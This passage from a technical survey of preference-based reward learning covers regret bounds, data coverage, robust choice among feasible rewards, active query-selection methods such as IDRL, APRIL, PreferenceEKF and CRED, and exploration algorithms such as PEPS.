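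The factor of 2 is necessary. Suppose one policy visits states with utility 0.6 at every step, another visits states with utility 0.4, and the agent estimates both utilities as 0.5. Each estimate is off by 0.1, so the policies look equally good, and an agent that chooses the worse one loses 0.2 utility per step.

With five steps, estimates within α = 0.1 guarantee a loss of at most 1. Lowering that limit to 0.1 requires estimates within 0.01. The number of comparisons in Drago and colleagues' bound would then be a hundred times larger, because it grows as 1/α².

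The agent may also have the dynamics wrong. Let η be the largest error in its estimated probability that an action leads to any given set of next states, and let all utilities lie between 0 and 1. Imagine running the same policy in the real and the estimated environment, with the random draws matched so that the two runs agree as often as possible. Each action separates them with probability at most η, so after t actions they are in different states with probability at most tη. Adding this up over the episode gives an error of at most H(H + 1)η/2 in the value of a policy. This error can again occur twice, once for π* and once for π̂, so the full bound is

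V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2Hα + H(H + 1)η.

With ten steps, the agent needs α = 0.005 to keep the first term at 0.1 and η of about 0.0009 to keep the second at 0.1. Errors in the dynamics matter more in long episodes because one wrong transition can affect every later state.

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound of the same form for an agent that learns from stored comparisons of trajectories. The bound has one term for the reward and another for the dynamics. The dynamics term contains H times the largest total reward of a trajectory, so it also grows as H² if the reward per step is at most 1.

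### What a perfect order leaves open

Both terms shrink as the agent collects more data of the right kind, but when an error-free judge compares states, the agent learns only their order. In the example with A, B and C, if u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The safe action is worth u(B), and the risky one is worth 0.5.

The worst-case regret of a policy is the most it can lose in an episode under any utility that fits the order. The safe action loses 0.5 if u(B) is 0, and the risky action loses 0.5 if u(B) is 1. An agent that chooses between them with equal probability loses 0.25 on average in each of these cases and less for any value in between. No other mixture has a lower worst-case regret, since choosing one action more often increases the average loss in the case where that action is wrong.

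If the risky action leads to A with probability p instead of 1/2, the worst-case regret is p for the safe action and 1 − p for the risky one. The best mixture takes the risky action with probability p and has worst-case regret p(1 − p). When p = 0.9, this is 0.09, only slightly less than the 0.1 for always taking the risky action.

The same calculation works for any environment. Let N_k(π) again be the average number of visits to the k best states, and set the best state's utility to 1 and the worst one's to 0. The utility gaps between neighbouring ranks then add up to 1, so by the earlier formula the difference in value between two policies is a weighted average of their differences in N_k. It is largest when nearly all the utility drops away at a single rank. The worst-case regret of π is therefore

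max over k of [N_k* − N_k(π)],

where N_k* is the highest N_k that any policy can achieve. With known dynamics, the agent can compute each N_k* and then minimise the largest shortfall with one linear program. The result is zero only if the order settles the choice.

The agent could reduce the regret to zero by asking the judge to choose between B for certain and the even gamble, but partial information about the gap also helps. If the agent knows only that u(B) lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the even mixture of these two options has a worst-case regret of 0.05.

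### Choosing among the rewards that fit

The even mixture is an example of a general method from Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They call all the rewards that agree with the feedback the feasible set. Most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from this set and treat it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the option whose largest loss over the set is smallest, and they call that loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. For the safe and risky actions it is 0.25, while acting on an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could lead to a loss of 0.5.

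Skalse and colleagues, by contrast, ask whether every reward in the set leads to the same choice. This yes-or-no test fails even when the wrong choice would lose almost no reward. Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the difference with two possible rewards. Under one, action a₁ is worth 1 and a₂ is worth 0. Under the other, a₁ is worth 1 − Δ and a₂ is worth 1. The best action differs, but if Δ is small, a₁ is nearly optimal under both.

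Mixing the two actions with equal probabilities is a poor choice when Δ is small, because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is correct. The robust choice takes a₁ with probability 1/(1 + Δ), which limits the loss to Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1, the agent takes a₁ about 91 per cent of the time and loses at most about 0.09.

The algorithm Rob-ReL estimates how much better one given policy is than another, which is a narrower task than choosing a policy. It finds the smallest and largest differences in value consistent with the feedback and returns their midpoint, so its error is at most half the distance between those two differences.

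In a small experiment, a simulated person called Alice assigned values to a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road. Rob-ReL received six pieces of feedback (one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three of trajectories) and had to estimate how much Alice preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39, but the feedback was consistent with anything from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a largest possible error of 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the feasible set could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes both negative and positive values, the feedback did not establish which policy Alice preferred.

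Guarding against the worst case makes sense if the agent has no idea which rewards are likely. An agent that has a probability for each reward could instead minimise its average loss, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007. If all values of u(B) from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the safe action, the risky action and the even mixture all lose 0.125 on average, so tossing a coin has no advantage.

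### Accurate on the data, wrong elsewhere

The bound 2Hα requires accurate estimates in every state. Learning from data usually guarantees only a small average error over the states in the data. Suppose the agent's estimates are exact except in one state, D, which makes up 1 per cent of the data. D is worth 0, but the agent values it at 1. The average error is only 0.01, but an agent that can stay in D will stay there and receive no reward.

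A low average error guarantees a good policy only if the data visit every relevant state often enough. An average error of e can include an error of size 1 at a state that the data visit with probability e, so no fixed average error is safe for every dataset. If every state makes up at least a share q of the data, no single error can exceed e/q and the loss is at most 2He/q, so the policy is guaranteed to be good once e is small compared with q.

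Coverage is how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would visit. The usual measure is the concentrability coefficient C. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines it as the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of how often the optimal policy visits a state-action pair to how often the data-collecting policy does. If the average error on the data is e, the average error along the optimal policy is at most C·e. The survey cites a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues for offline learning, where the agent has only a fixed dataset. With ordinary rewards and S states, a number of samples proportional to SH²C/ε² is enough for an ε-optimal policy. If C is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data.

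However, covering the optimal policy is not enough for an agent that acts on unadjusted estimates. In the proof of the 2Hα bound, step 1 needs accurate estimates in the states that π* visits, and step 3 needs them in the states that π̂ visits. The agent chooses π̂ because its estimated value is high, so π̂ may lead to overrated states that the data hardly cover. Pessimism avoids this problem by using estimates low enough that V̂(π) never exceeds V(π). Step 3 then adds nothing to the bound, and only the coverage of π* matters.

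Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, recommends estimating coverage before deploying a policy learned offline. If coverage is poor, he advises reporting a range for the policy's value and waiting for more data.

### Coverage of comparisons

An agent that learns from comparisons needs data that cover differences in reward as well as transitions. Suppose the agent has explored every state in a building with two rooms, but the judge has only compared states within the same room. The agent knows the dynamics and the order inside each room, but not which room is better. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives a separate condition for each kind of coverage. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning needs only the condition on transitions.

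Comparisons also complicate pessimism because they determine only differences in reward, not absolute levels. Zhan and colleagues therefore measure every policy against a reference. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, finds the reward function that best fits the answers and keeps it along with all others that fit almost as well. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case advantage over the reference, across these reward functions, is largest.

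If the reference is the policy that collected the data, the new policy should do at least as well, as long as the true reward is among those the algorithm keeps. Repeating the old policy has zero advantage under every reward, so the algorithm can always choose a policy whose worst-case advantage is not negative.

In the example with A, B and C, such an agent repeats what it did before. If its reference is the safe action, it stays with that action because it could do 0.5 worse by switching to the risky one. If its reference is the risky action, it stays with that. Its worst-case regret is 0.5, twice that of the even mixture. This pessimism keeps the agent from doing worse than before, while Lazzati and Metelli's choice limits how much worse it can do than the best policy.

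### Judging whole runs

It is harder to determine how much the data must cover when the judge compares trajectories. Suppose the data are collected by choosing randomly between two actions, with equal probability, at each of ten steps. For a policy that follows one fixed sequence of actions, the ratio C for individual steps is 2, because each action is chosen half the time. But the full sequence appears on average only once in 1,024 runs, so the same ratio for whole trajectories is 1,024.

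In the worst case, Zhan and colleagues need a number of comparisons that grows with the trajectory ratio and κ². They also prove that coverage of individual steps is not always enough, because for some data distributions with such coverage, every learner loses an amount that does not shrink with more comparisons.

In a two-step example, the agent chooses a or b, passes through the same state either way, and then chooses c or d. If the data contain only the runs a–c and b–d, the agent can overvalue a and d by 0.5 each and undervalue b and c by 0.5 each. Its totals are then right for every run in the data, but it overvalues the new run a–d by 1. Each action occurs in half of the runs, so coverage of individual steps looks good.

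The error disappears if the data contain all four combinations. For all four totals to be right, a and b must have the same error, and c and d must have the opposite one, so every run gets the correct total. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove a general version of this argument in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* If the data-collecting policy chooses actions based only on the current state, what happens before a state is independent of what happens after it, given that state. Errors before and after the state can then cancel consistently only if each is nearly constant. States where this fails must be rare in the data, so a new policy also visits them rarely, at most C times as often, where C is the factor for individual steps.

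As a result, the average error in a trajectory's total reward under the new policy is at most a constant times √(H³·C·E), where E is the average squared error on the data. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from total rewards needs at most a polynomial factor in H more data than learning from a reward at every step. This is compatible with the lower bound of Zhan and colleagues because their setting allows the two trajectories in a comparison to come from different distributions and requires good coverage from only one. Jia and colleagues draw both trajectories from the same policy.

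They extend the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, but the error bound then includes a factor of e^(2V), where V is the largest total reward. Like κ, this factor grows exponentially. Their basic method also requires the data to cover every policy the agent might choose, although they show that with pessimism the data only needs to cover the optimal policy. The benefit of step-level coverage disappears when each state contains the whole history, as in a language model that adds each new token to its context.

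In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) calculate more exactly how much data an agent needs when it sees only total rewards. Their pessimistic algorithm, OPAC, learns a reward for each step and a policy together. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, and the agent's models can represent the true rewards and values, OPAC needs a number of labelled trajectories proportional to H⁴C/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

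They also prove that any method can need a multiple of H⁴/ε² trajectories, even with deterministic dynamics and C at most 2. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε², so in a ten-step task, not having those rewards raises the lower bound by about a factor of ten. For C = 2 and a loss of at most 0.5 out of a possible 10, the formula gives 80,000 trajectories, before constants and logarithms.

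With comparisons instead of numerical totals, Ren and Xie obtain the same leading dependence on H, C and ε, with extra constant factors that depend on the judge's noise. These factors are defined over the range of totals from 0 to H, so, like κ, they could be large in long tasks.

All these results assume that the value of a run is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider tasks in which a run counts only if every step succeeds, like entering a password without learning which characters are wrong. With two choices at each step, random data contain the right choice half the time, so coverage of individual steps is good. But almost every run fails, and a failure reveals almost nothing about which step went wrong. They prove that the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^H. For 20 steps, their bound implies that it takes at least 262,144 trajectories to bring the average loss below 1/8. This problem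 arises when a judge rejects a run for a single bad state, but not when the hidden order's utilities add up over the states.

A judge who compares individual actions can make the task easier. Zhan and colleagues consider a judge who compares actions by their long-term value, assuming that the agent behaves optimally afterwards. The data then need to cover the states the best policy visits and the actions available there, but not whole trajectories. The difficulty depends on how much one action can matter rather than on the total reward of an episode. But the judge has to know how the rest of the episode would go under optimal play.

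No offline method can fully avoid the effects of poor coverage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves a coverage-dependent lower bound for every method that uses only pairwise preferences sampled from a fixed starting policy.

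## Which states should the agent compare next?

Binary insertion saves comparisons because each question rules out about half of the places where a new state could belong. Active-learning rules extend this idea to noisy answers and to states described by features. The agent scores every candidate pair, asks about the highest-scoring pair, updates its beliefs and repeats.

### Five selection rules

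Uncertainty sampling chooses the pair whose answer the agent is least able to predict. If the agent expects the first state to win with probability p, the score is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p = 1/2 and zero when the agent is certain. The rule takes little computation, since it needs only one prediction per pair, or 4,950 for 100 states.

Under another rule, the agent chooses the comparison that comes closest to halving the version space, the set of orders that fit all the answers so far. If the first state ranks higher in N₁ of these orders and lower in N₂, the comparison's score is min(N₁, N₂) / (N₁ + N₂). With 100 states, the agent starts with about 10¹⁵⁸ orders, far too many to list. Lopes and Montesano (2014) note in their survey of these methods, *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*, that an agent generally can't compute the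 version space and has to approximate it.

Query by committee uses a sample of models instead of the full set. The agent trains M models on the same answers, for example neural networks with different starting weights. If a share v of the models predict that the first state in a pair will win, the pair's score is v(1 − v), which is highest when the committee splits evenly. The agent has to train M models and make M predictions for every pair.

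Expected information gain also takes account of how confident each model is. If model m gives the first state a probability pₘ of winning, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities, the score is

H(p̄) − average of H(pₘ).

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is now. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the agent knew which model was right. For 100 models and 4,950 pairs, the agent calculates 495,000 probabilities before each question. It is harder to draw the models from the posterior, which is their probability distribution given the answers so far.

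If the judge never errs, the remaining orders are equally likely and the committee represents all of them, these four rules choose the same pair. With a noisy judge they can disagree:

| Models' predictions that the first state wins | Uncertainty | Committee disagreement | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.51 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Half 0.51, half 0.49 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.0003 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

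In the top row, every model predicts that the judge will choose almost at random, so the answer would reveal nothing. Uncertainty sampling would still give the pair nearly the highest possible score and could select it repeatedly. Committee disagreement avoids this case but gives the other two rows the same score, because it counts only which state each model favours, not by how much.

Optimal experimental design comes from statistics and chooses measurements that make the estimates as precise as possible. Suppose a state's utility is a weighted sum of d features, and let x be the difference between the features of two states. Under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the information collected so far is approximately

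Λ = λI + Σ p(1 − p)·x·xᵀ,

where the sum runs over past comparisons, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. The inverse Λ⁻¹ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A standard version, called D-optimal design, chooses the pair with the largest p(1 − p)·xᵀΛ⁻¹x. The factor xᵀΛ⁻¹x is the variance of the estimated difference in utility, and p(1 − p) is the slope of the logistic curve. The rule therefore favours pairs that differ in poorly known features but are close enough in utility for the answers to be informative. Scoring a pair takes about d² multiplications once the agent has Λ⁻¹.

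### Learning the order or finding the best state

Suppose the agent knows that A beats B but has not yet placed C. Three orders remain: CAB, ACB and ABC. If they are equally likely, comparing C with either A or B gives H(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits of information about the order. Either comparison leaves two possible orders two-thirds of the time, in which case the agent needs one more comparison.

Suppose the agent knows that A beats B and only needs to find the best state. Comparing A with C always identifies it, because the winner must also beat B. Comparing B with C identifies it only if B wins, since A must then be the best. If C wins, the best state could still be A or C.

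| | Compare A with C | Compare B with C |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the order | 0.92 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Chance of identifying the best state | 100% | 33% |
| Information about which state is best | 0.92 bits | 0.25 bits |

Lopes and Montesano call these two aims the learning problem and the optimisation problem. In the learning problem, the loss is the total error of the estimated function over all its inputs. In the optimisation problem, the loss is the gap between the highest true value and the true value of the input with the highest estimate. An agent can do well on the optimisation problem even if its estimates for nearly all other inputs are poor.

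The usefulness of a comparison depends on the environment's dynamics as well as on what the agent knows about the order, because the agent may be unable to reach the best state. If it can reach B and C but not A, it should compare B with C, even though that comparison gives less information about which state is best overall. If it can reach only B, it needs no further comparison.

### Information-directed reward learning

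Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions that help the agent decide between policies. They assume that acting in the environment is easy and getting answers from the expert is hard. In their example, a robot on a small grid has only four moves to collect food for a person. It doesn't know how the person rates the four foods, but only two routes could be optimal. Both include the cherry and neither includes the pear, so the robot asks only two questions, about the apple and the corn. A robot that tried to learn every reward equally well would ask four.

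The same reasoning works in any environment because a policy's expected return depends on how often it visits each state. If f_π(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under policy π, with later visits discounted, the difference in return between two policies is

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ [f_π₁(s) − f_π₂(s)]·r(s).

A state that both policies visit equally often drops out of the sum. Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and repeats four steps:

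1. It draws several reward functions from this distribution and finds a good policy for each. These become the candidate policies.
2. It selects the two candidates π₁ and π₂ for which the entropy of G(π₁) − G(π₂) is highest.
3. It selects the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about G(π₁) − G(π₂).
4. It asks the question and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule.

When the questions run out, the agent uses the policy that is best for the average reward under its final distribution.

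Lindner and colleagues considered choosing the question whose answer gives the most information about which policy is optimal. That would require a probability for every possible policy, and the agent might use questions to separate two policies with almost the same return. Using the difference in return avoids both problems. Finding the candidate policies still takes a lot of computation because each one requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. To reduce this, the agent can update the candidates only occasionally, starting each update from the previous ones.

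The calculation is exact if the agent models the rewards as a Gaussian process, in which the rewards of any group of states have a joint normal distribution. In the second step, the agent then selects the pair of policies whose difference has the largest variance, and in the third, it selects the question that leaves that variance smallest. Suppose the robot's routes differ only in that one includes the apple and the other the corn, and the foods' ratings are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference between the routes has a variance of 2. An exact rating of the apple reduces it to 1, and an exact rating of the corn then reduces it to 0. Rating the cherry or the pear leaves it at 2.

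With a linear model, this is a form of optimal experimental design for estimating one quantity. Suppose the agent knows the value of speed fairly precisely but has little idea of the value of stability. With a D-optimal design, it would ask about stability. But if the candidate policies are equally stable and differ only in speed, an agent using IDRL would ask about speed, because a better estimate of stability could not affect the choice between them.

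IDRL can ask for numerical ratings or comparisons of single states or trajectories. Lindner and colleagues discuss an earlier method, by Wilde and colleagues (2020), that also tries to distinguish between policies but can only compare policies that might be optimal. Comparing two individual states is sometimes more useful.

Lindner and colleagues tested the Gaussian-process version and a neural-network version that learns from comparisons. The simulated tasks included driving and continuous control in MuJoCo. They report performance similar to or better than that of earlier methods, with significantly fewer queries. The advantage should be largest when many uncertain states don't affect the choice of policy, and it disappears when every uncertain reward matters equally.

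Once the agent knows the full order, asking an error-free judge to compare states has zero information gain, even if the difference in return is still uncertain. No selection rule can change this, so IDRL would need a different kind of question, such as a comparison of trajectories.

### APRIL: comparing each new run with the best so far

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) is an early method that combines active ranking with a direct search for a policy. Its motivating application is swarm robotics, where an expert may be unable to write a reward function or demonstrate the right behaviour for one robot but can still judge the result. In each round, the agent demonstrates a run and the expert says whether it is better than the best run so far. In the three-order example, an agent whose best state was A could therefore compare C with A but would never compare B with C.

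APRIL describes a run by the share of time it spends in each of several clusters of sensor and motor readings. It treats the run's utility as a weighted sum of these shares, w·u, and considers all the weights w that fit the expert's answers. The ideal score for a new run u, when the best run so far is u*, is the expected utility of selection:

average over w of max(w·u, w·u*).

This score is the average utility of the better run after the expert has chosen. It can favour a different comparison than information gain does. Suppose the best run so far is worth 0.3. One challenger is equally likely to be worth 0.35 or 0.25, and another is worth 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise worth 0. Comparing the best run with the first challenger gives one bit of information but scores only 0.325. Comparing it with the second gives 0.47 bits but scores 0.37, because the agent keeps its current best run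 if the challenger turns out to be worthless.

Averaging over all possible weights takes too much computation in a large space. APRIL instead divides the weights into those that give the challenger a higher score and those that give the current best run a higher score. For each group, it uses a support vector machine, a standard method for finding a separating boundary, to choose one representative set of weights, and uses the results to estimate how likely the group is. The agent then averages the score over several runs of a policy.

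Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on a simulated cancer treatment and on mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. In the cancer task, the agent chose a drug dose each month for a year, and a simulated expert preferred the run with the lowest final sum of tumour size and toxicity. The policies were neural networks with 397 parameters for the cancer task and 37 for mountain car.

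APRIL was tested against inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. Helped by the demonstration, inverse reinforcement learning found the optimal policy in the second round on the cancer task and after seven rounds on average on mountain car. APRIL matched it after 15 rounds on both tasks, with one yes-or-no answer per round. CMA-ES, a general-purpose evolutionary search method, did not match them in the rounds tested. A few answers can therefore be enough on small tasks, but the experiments didn't include a version of APRIL with random questions, so they don't show how much of the saving came from choosing the questions well.

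### Sampling neural networks in a smaller space

Estimating information gain requires samples from the posterior, which are hard to obtain for a neural network. An extended Kalman filter can keep a normal distribution over the network's weights and update it after each answer, but the size of the covariance matrix grows with the square of the number of weights. A network with 5,000 weights needs a matrix with 25 million entries.

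Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduce the cost with a method called PreferenceEKF. It first trains the network on eight comparisons and records how its weights change. It then finds 200 directions that capture most of this change and represents the weights as

θ = Az + θ*,

where θ* is the result of the initial training, A contains the 200 directions and z gives the position along each. The filter tracks only z, so its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. To choose a question, the agent samples 100 values of z, converts them into 100 networks and calculates the information gain for the pairs in its pool.

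Zhou and Biyik ran their main experiments on 12 simulated tasks in locomotion, hand control and maze navigation. For each task, the agent had a pool of 150,000 pairs of trajectory segments and could ask 60 questions after the initial eight. A simulated judge answered according to the Bradley-Terry model, and roughly 5 to 15 per cent of its answers were mistaken. Zhou and Biyik then measured how well each reward model predicted the answers to 3,000 other comparisons.

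With active questions, PreferenceEKF predicted these answers better than an ensemble of five networks and two other methods. It performed about as well as a method that samples the weights of the network's last layer by Markov chain Monte Carlo, but took 12 minutes instead of 780. It was also about five times as fast as the ensemble. Much of this speed advantage comes from updating on only the newest answer, while the other methods reprocess all the answers.

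When Zhou and Biyik used the learned rewards for offline reinforcement learning, the better predictions did not lead to better policies. All the methods produced policies with similar returns, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward. One possible reason is that the questions were chosen to improve the reward model rather than the choice of policy, which is the distinction behind IDRL. The test may also be insensitive to the quality of the rewards, because offline algorithms, as Zhou and Biyik note, largely ignore rewards when their data consist of expert behaviour.

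### Changing the environment to ask a better question

A fixed environment may not contain an informative comparison. If every route to a robot's destination is paved, no comparison of routes can reveal whether the user minds the robot crossing grass. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, therefore choose the environment together with the trajectories. Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and searches at two levels:

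1. It proposes an environment, for example by changing the surface of some roads on a simulated map.
2. It draws possible weights from its current belief and keeps a varied subset of them.
3. It finds the trajectory that would be best in this environment under each set of weights.
4. It calculates the expected information gain for every pair of these trajectories and keeps the best pair.
5. It uses the result to propose a more promising environment, and finally shows the user the best pair found in any of them.

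With 20 environments and ten sets of weights, the agent would have to plan 200 trajectories and score 900 pairs for each question. Tung and colleagues list this amount of computation as a limitation.

They tested the method with ten simulated users in each of three tasks: landing a spacecraft, moving a cup across a cluttered table and delivering food along a road network. The environments varied in wind, object positions and road surfaces. The final correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.998 for the spacecraft, 0.979 for the cup and 0.906 for the food delivery. An alternative that planned only for the average weights, in a fixed environment, levelled off at about 0.6. Removing either the search over environments or the varied weights made learning slower or less accurate.

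In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each of three methods. In the table task, the median correlation was 0.97 for CRED, 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments and 0.51 for planning with the average weights. In the navigation task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. Participants also found CRED's comparisons easier to make. However, the researchers had told them which preferences to express, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study tested how well the methods recover a known reward, not how well they discover what people want.

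CRED is designed to learn all the weights, including those that would not affect the best policy in the current environment. This makes sense for a robot that will work in many places, because a feature that is irrelevant on one map may matter on the next. IDRL is better suited to an agent that will stay in one environment. CRED also shows the user imagined scenes, so it does not suit problems where the agent can ask only about states it has visited.

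### When random questions do as well

Random questions can match active ones if the learner already makes good use of every answer. Zhou and Biyik compared active and random questions for five ways of representing uncertainty in a network. The scores below summarise prediction quality over all 60 questions, and the p-values come from one-sided tests of whether active questions did better.

| Method | Gain from active questions | p-value |
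|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 | below 0.001 |

Dropout gets different predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units, and the Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights. The ensemble gained the most from active questions, but even with them it scored 0.05 below PreferenceEKF with active questions and about 0.04 below PreferenceEKF with random ones. In this experiment, changing the model of uncertainty helped more than choosing the questions.

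These gains also depend on the selection rule. When Zhou and Biyik replaced information gain with committee disagreement or uncertainty sampling, active questions no longer improved the average results of PreferenceEKF or the MCMC method. With answers from many real people, no method did better with active questions than with random ones, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the people had different preferences, which a model of a single judge can't represent.

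Active selection can also lose its advantage over random selection as the number of dimensions grows, as Akrour and colleagues found when they tested APRIL's score on an artificial ranking problem with 10 to 100 dimensions. They approximated a region of possible weights by the centre of the largest ball that fits inside it, and this approximation becomes less accurate in high dimensions.

Random trajectories can contain more variety than planned ones. In its simulated navigation task, CRED beat every randomised alternative except random trajectories in random environments. These trajectories did not have to reach the destination, so they covered more combinations of features. People in the user study found such trajectories harder to compare, an effect that doesn't appear with a simulated judge.

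All the rules described here are greedy: they choose one question at a time, without planning the whole sequence. Lopes and Montesano explain that this works well when questions have diminishing returns, meaning that each adds less information the more questions the agent has already asked. If, in addition, no question reduces the total information, greedily choosing a fixed number of questions obtains at least 63 per cent of the information in the best possible set of that size. Without diminishing returns, greedy selection can be much worse than random selection.

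Active selection also had little or no benefit over random sampling in experiments on language models. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested it in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of its own answers, one preferred to the other. The paper attributes the result to the variety of answers the models already generate and to what they learned before this training. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters and only one active strategy, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs of answers by their difference in estimated reward.

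## How can the agent reach the states it needs to compare?

The selection rules above assume that the agent can ask about any pair of states. If the agent has to visit the states first, the number of samples it needs depends on how it explores.

Suppose the environment is a chain of ten steps, each with two actions. One action moves the agent forward, and the other puts it in a dead end for the rest of the episode. An agent that acts at random reaches the end once in 1,024 episodes on average. An agent that remembers where each action led needs at most 11 episodes, and six on average, because every failure reveals the right action for one more step. Ordering all 12 states (the start, the ten states after it and the dead end) takes at most 33 comparisons, so the random agent spends nearly all its effort on reaching the last state.

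The agent doesn't need to order states that no policy can reach, because their utilities don't affect the value of any policy. If only 20 of 100 states are reachable, binary insertion takes at most 69 comparisons instead of 573. States that are very hard to reach also matter little if all utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the agent assigns such a state a utility of 0, it loses at most the highest average number of visits per episode that any policy makes to that state. It could therefore ignore 100 states that no policy visits more than once per 1,000 episodes on average, and lose at most 0.1 per episode. But it has to explore to find out which states are this hard to reach.

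### Exploring without a reward

In reward-free exploration, the agent learns its way around the environment before it knows what is worth pursuing there. Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, credit Jin and colleagues (2020) with the first study of this setting. In their version for small environments, the agent repeats four steps:

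1. It estimates from its data how likely each action is to lead to each next state. If it has never tried an action in some state, it treats all next states as equally likely.
2. It gives each state-action pair a bonus in place of a reward. If it has tried the pair N times, the bonus is the sum of one term proportional to 1/√N and another proportional to 1/N, so the bonus shrinks as the pair becomes familiar.
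3. It works out which policy would collect the largest total bonus if its estimates were right.
4. It follows this policy for one episode and adds the trajectory to its data.

Because the agent plans ahead, it will pass through many familiar states to reach an unfamiliar one. As a result, the data include states that a random agent would hardly ever see.

When the agent later receives a reward function, it plans with the stored data. Kong and Yang prove that the bonuses from the exploration phase also bound the error in these plans. After enough episodes, no policy can collect much bonus, which means that no policy leads through states where the estimates are poor. The proof works for any reward between 0 and 1 per step, so the agent can use the same data for many tasks.

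Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, require only that the error in the estimated transition probabilities is small on average over the states that each policy visits. The estimates can therefore be poor in a state that every policy rarely reaches. This requirement is less demanding than the earlier bound on lost value, which used the largest error η in any transition probability.

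With S states, A actions and H steps per episode, Kong and Yang's agent needs a number of episodes proportional to H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε, up to logarithmic factors, to keep its loss to at most ε. It doesn't need the judge during these episodes. For ten states, four actions, five steps and a loss of at most 0.5 out of a possible 5, the formula gives 200,000 episodes before constants and logarithmic factors.

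### Exploring and asking state by state

Xu and colleagues combine exploration with comparisons in an algorithm called Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS). It begins with the states at the last step and works backwards. For each state s it does the following:

1. It sets an artificial reward of 1 for reaching s and 0 for everything else, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn how to get there.
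2. When it reaches s, it tries one action and then follows the best policy it has found for the remaining steps.
3. When it reaches s again, it tries a second action in the same way and asks the judge which of the two continuations was better.
4. It passes the answer to a dueling bandit algorithm, which chooses the next two actions to compare and eventually picks a winner for s.

The judge must therefore be able to compare parts of trajectories that start in the same state. Xu and colleagues also assume that each state can occur at only one step of the episode, and they still assume that a policy's chance of winning rises with its advantage in value.

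They scale rewards so that the best policy's value is at most 1. In the version of PEPS that saves comparisons, the agent stops asking about a state once it has found a good enough action there. It needs a number of comparisons proportional to H²SA/ε² and a number of steps in the environment proportional to

H³S²A/ε³ + H³S⁴A/ε,

up to logarithmic factors.

If the agent has a simulator that can start in any state, the bound on comparisons stays the same, but the bound on steps falls to H³SA/ε². So in these bounds, having to travel to each state adds steps but no comparisons. For 50 states, four actions, five steps per episode and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 2.5 million steps with a simulator and about 32 billion without one.

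A second version of PEPS keeps requesting comparisons until its exploration budget for each state runs out. This divides the first term in the number of steps by H/ε but multiplies the number of comparisons by S/H. The second term, H³S⁴A/ε, stays the same, and in the first version it is the larger term unless ε is below 1/S. With 50 states, the second version therefore can't cut the number of steps by more than half unless ε is below 0.02. At ε = 0.1 and H = 5, it would use ten times as many comparisons and still take almost as many steps.

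PEPS2, a variant of the second version, learns a route to every state and estimates how often that route succeeds before it asks for any comparisons. The agent can then accept less accuracy for states that are harder to reach. For a state it can reach at most 1 per cent of the time, the error may be ten times as large as for a state it can always reach, so the agent needs about a hundredth as many comparisons.

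Xu and colleagues prove that any algorithm can need a number of comparisons proportional to SA/ε², so PEPS is within a factor of H² of the best possible result. The bound on steps seems to be much looser. In one experiment, the agent crossed a four-by-four grid by moving right or down, and three random squares each held a reward of 1/3. With two to eight episodes per non-final square, PEPS almost always found the exact optimal policy when the judge made very few mistakes. For this grid, the second term of the bound alone gives about 47 million episodes at ε = 0.1. PEPS also beat two earlier methods by more than two standard deviations on random decision processes with 20 states and five steps.

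### Exploring first and asking afterwards

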